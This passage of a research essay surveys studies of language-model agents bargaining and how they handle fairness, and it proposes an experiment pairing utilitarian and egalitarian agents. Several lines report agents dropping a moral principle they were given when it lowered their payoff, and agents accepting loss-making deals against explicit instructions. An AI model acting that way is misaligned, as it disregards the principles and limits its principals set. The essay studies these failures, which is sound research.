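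The way a question is posed also affects what a model treats as fair. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that models asked to devise an allocation departed from people's preferences and failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some behaved very differently when they chose from a list of options.

### What happens when the habits meet

If a model regarded the division it reaches with a copy of itself as the only fair one, we could predict when it would clash with another model. Liang and Xu paired the three companies' most capable models in both roles, with 240 negotiations for each pairing. The table gives the sum of two self-play shares: what the buyer's model takes as a buyer and what the seller's model takes as a seller. If the total is above 100, the two models cannot both get their usual shares.

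| Buyer | Seller | Self-play shares added together | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 153.5% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 137.5% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 116.0% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 84.0% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 62.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 46.5% | 66% |

All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. When Qwen3-Max bought from GPT-5.2, it gave up about a third of its usual gain as a buyer, and GPT-5.2 also settled for less than usual. Both models adjusted, unlike the fixed-norm agents that Stastny and colleagues trained. The result doesn't rule out incompatible norms among language models, but it shows that large differences in how they divide gains need not lead to breakdown.

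### Agreeableness

A model that concedes easily can hide a disagreement about fairness, because it may accept a deal even on terms it would rate as unfair. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this tendency to concede when 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program played the same trading game. Players in groups of three took turns proposing exchanges of coloured chips. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, and each player knew only their own values, except for green chips, which were worth 50 cents to everyone.

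People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. A Bayesian agent, which estimated the other players' values and updated its estimates whenever they accepted or refused, asked for more chips than it gave. It was often refused but still made the most money. Although people and GPT-4o bargained differently, their totals were similar in the version with three colours, where people captured 59 percent of the possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62 percent.

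Qian and colleagues interpret the people's even exchanges as a fairness norm. This is plausible, but people may also have traded chips one for one because it is simple, and doing so doesn't equalise gains when the chips have different values. In a survey after the game, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. The researchers never mixed people, models and programs in one group, so the study can't show whether people who want even exchanges would fail to agree with the Bayesian agent, the pairing where breakdown seems most likely. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

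Ríos and colleagues found that some newer models still accept very unequal terms. In their version of the ultimatum game, which allows several rounds of offers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 units when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. A responder that insisted on an equal split would have refused most of those deals.

Agents may also abandon a principle they have been given. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed agents in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs. If the same is true in bargaining, agents are likely to drop principles that favour the other side more readily than principles that favour themselves, as the students in Pham and colleagues' experiment did. Each side would then keep the principles most likely to clash with the other's.

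### Fairness and aggression as instructions

Talks between language models often fail under some instructions. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma3-12B divide road space, one acting for all the autonomous vehicles and the other for all the human-driven ones. The agents had up to five rounds to agree. In each round, both claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than the whole. The value of a deal fell by 10 percent with each extra round. If the agents never agreed, each group got road space in proportion to its traffic density.

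The prompts told an aggressive agent to get as much road as possible, even at the other group's expense, and told a fairness-oriented agent to seek a division fair to both. Overall, 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4 percent) ended in agreement, but the rate depended heavily on these instructions:

| Instructions | Trials | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 270 | 31% |
| Only the human-driven side fairness-oriented | 270 | 63% |
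| Only the autonomous side fairness-oriented | 270 | 85% |
| Both fairness-oriented | 270 | 99.6% |

Most of these failures came from agents instructed to take what they could. The experiment didn't assign rival principles to any pair, since the fairness prompt doesn't define a fair division. An agent could have chosen equal shares, shares in proportion to traffic, or extra room for human drivers, who need longer gaps between cars. All but one of the 270 fairness-oriented pairs still agreed. Because the same model played both sides, both agents may have applied the same rule, or they may have prioritized reaching a deal over any rule.

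Comparing agreement rates across traffic densities gives a rough check for a hidden clash between equal and proportional division. The two principles coincide when the two groups have equal densities, so a clash should cause more failures when the densities differ. Zhou and colleagues instead found the least agreement at equal densities (57.5 percent), compared with 73.3 percent when human-driven traffic was denser and 68.5 percent when autonomous traffic was denser. However, these figures combine all four sets of instructions, so the aggressive pairs could mask a smaller effect among the others.

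In one condition, an appeal to principle may have contributed to the failures. In half the trials, the prompts also explained traffic flow and safety, including the fact that human drivers need more space. When only the human-driven side was fairness-oriented, this information lowered the agreement rate from 70.4 to 54.8 percent. *Sharing the Road* (2026), which studies the same kind of bargaining, suggests that the agent for human drivers used safety margins and slow reactions to justify larger claims. Its opponent was not fairness-oriented and had no interest in this justification. When both sides were fairness-oriented, the same information barely reduced agreement, and 134 of 135 pairs reached a deal.

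The failed talks also look more like a contest than a dispute over principle. In one example, the combined claims rose from 1.05 to 1.13, 1.15, 1.30 and finally 1.42. Someone who believes a particular share is fair has a reason to repeat that claim, but not to raise it each time the other side objects. In all 330 failed trials, an agent raised its claim at least once after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to concede. This happened in only 20 of the 750 successful trials, though successful talks were often shorter and gave the agents fewer chances to do so.

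The larger group also lost fairly little if bargaining failed. After five rounds, a share kept $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of its original value, so a side with 80 percent of the traffic could refuse every compromise and still receive a share worth $0.8 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.52$. The breakdown rule, proportional division, was itself one of the possible fairness principles. An agent that favored it could therefore get its preferred shares by waiting, although the delay reduced their value.

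### Telling agents what the other side wants

If deals fail because each side does not know the other's preferences, sharing those preferences should make failures less common. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with Qwen3-235B-A22B, and repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. For each side, no deal was worth the same as its worst possible contract, so almost any contract left both better off than no deal.

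| Who knew the other side's priorities | No deal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 12% |
| Only the seller | 22% |
| Both | 14% |

Telling both sides made almost no difference. Each row covers only 100 negotiations, so even the rise to 22 percent could be due to chance. In a second experiment in the same study, 5 percent of negotiations failed when neither side was informed and 13 percent failed when both were. The failure rate with neither side informed therefore varied between the experiments by nearly as much as any change the information produced.

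Agents that learned the other side's priorities understood them, but often used this information to please the other side. Payoffs ranged from 0 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average payoff rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Sellers gave up the model or interior they preferred without getting a higher price in return.

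Even the informed agents fell some way short of the full information in Fearon's puzzle. They saw a ranked list of priorities rather than exact payoffs, and nobody told them what the other side thought was fair. Poor coordination could also explain the failures. In one exchange, the buyer proposed a sensible package and the seller replied with another, but the two were incompatible.

In the supply-chain study, by contrast, only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and a buyer facing high demand could gain by pretending it was low. Yet only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model failed. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, while the theoretical benchmark is 1.25. That benchmark already accounts for the buyer's private information, so that alone doesn't explain the extra delay. The car sale, with ten terms instead of two, had a higher failure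 rate even when both sides knew each other's priorities. The two games differ too much for a precise comparison, but a failure rate alone is evidently a poor guide to how much the agents knew.

Opening offers also influence the outcome, for reasons unrelated to fairness. In the car sales, the final price depended strongly on the first price mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues measured the same effect in self-play and found a rank correlation between opening and final prices of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means that the order of the opening prices perfectly predicts the order of the final ones. Two models could therefore end up with different divisions because they open differently, even if they would give the same answer about what is fair.

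### Bad deals instead of failed ones

Agents that usually reach agreement can still miss much of the possible joint gain. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which agents negotiate over goods and services such as phones, taxi rides and apartments without knowing each other's preferences. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B. Only 0.6 to 8.2 percent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the average deal captured just 57 to 67 percent of the possible joint gain.

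Liu and colleagues found that few deals were both efficient and reasonably even. They counted a deal as both if it came within 5 percentage points of the maximum joint gain and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. For a fully efficient deal, this allows any split up to about 72/28. No model met the standard in more than 8.9 percent of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to full efficiency most often, in 21.2 percent of its deals, but many of these were uneven. The agents usually missed packages that would have been better for both sides, which is a different problem from rejecting a good package as unfair.

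The benchmark's main score is also based on a particular principle of fairness. It measures the quality of a deal as four times the product of the two sides' shares, a version of Nash's rule. An 80/20 division of the whole gain scores $4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, and so does a deal that gives each side 40 percent and wastes the rest. A utilitarian would prefer the first deal and an egalitarian the second. A developer who trained agents to maximise this score would teach them one principle of division, perhaps unintentionally.

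Poor arithmetic can even lead agents to accept deals they should reject. In the supply-chain study's self-play negotiations, 138 deals gave one side an expected loss, although the prompts told agents to reject such terms. These deals outnumbered failed negotiations by almost six to one. They made up 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's, while GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max made none. In most cases the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. An agent that can't tell whether a deal loses money is unlikely to notice that the deal violates a principle of fairness.

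### An experiment that would isolate the norm

A limited literature search found no study that gives two language-model agents different fairness principles while both know all the payoffs. The closest is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which an agent with an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, negotiates over hospital triage with an agent that has no framework or is biased. It tests whether one principled agent can improve the outcome, but it doesn't have two agents negotiate from different fairness principles.

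The $(4,1)/(2,2)$ game would allow a direct test. Both agents would see the payoffs and have ten rounds to agree on a probability $p$ that both play B, with both playing S otherwise. A program would run the lottery and carry out the result, so neither could break the agreement. If they didn't agree, both would get zero. Every value of $p$ gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, so neither side would have a material reason to prefer breakdown.

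The prompt would give each agent a principle but would not tell it to refuse anything. An order to accept only one outcome would build the breakdown into the instructions. There are four pairings:

| Player 1's principle | Player 2's principle | Player 1 claims | Player 2 claims | Can an agreement satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 4 | 1 | Yes, $p = 1$ |
| Egalitarian | Egalitarian | 2 | 2 | Yes, $p = 0$ |
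| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | 4 | 2 | No |
| Egalitarian | Utilitarian | 2 | 1 | Yes, any $p$ |

If agents use their principles to set the least they will accept, only the third pairing should fail unusually often. If they insist on the exact outcome their principle recommends, the fourth should as well. Half the pairs in each row would learn each other's principles before bargaining. If this removed the extra failures, the agents had probably misjudged each other. If the failures continued, at least some agents were unwilling or unable to adapt.

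A final offer would help separate these possibilities. If talks failed, the program would pick one agent at random and privately offer it the other's terms, with no later game that its answer could affect. A refusal would then have to come from a dislike of the terms or a policy of refusing them, not from a wrong guess about the other side.

Several controls would deal with the other causes of failure:

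- Some agents would receive only an instruction to get as much as possible. If they failed as often as agents with opposing principles, the principles would add nothing to ordinary stubbornness.
- Some pairs would play the symmetric game with payoffs of $(3,2)$ and $(2,3)$, where an even lottery satisfies both principles. Frequent failures there would point to the wording of the prompts.
- Each agent would calculate the payoffs for a few values of $p$ before bargaining, so that the experimenter could report mistakes in arithmetic separately.
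- Both agents would submit their first claims at the same time, which would stop either from anchoring on the other's opening offer.

The sealed claims would also reveal disagreements that agreeable agents later hide by giving way. If opposing principles led to incompatible first claims but almost every pair still reached a deal, the agents would have different norms but not insist on them. The experimenter could then see which side gave way and how long it took. After testing one model against a copy of itself, she could pair models from different companies without assigning any principles, to find out whether their existing norms ever clash.

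The experiment would not have to be large. It would need about 140 negotiations for each combination of pairing and disclosure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 15 percent. The eight combinations would take about 1,120 negotiations, not counting controls, which is roughly as many as Zhou and colleagues ran.
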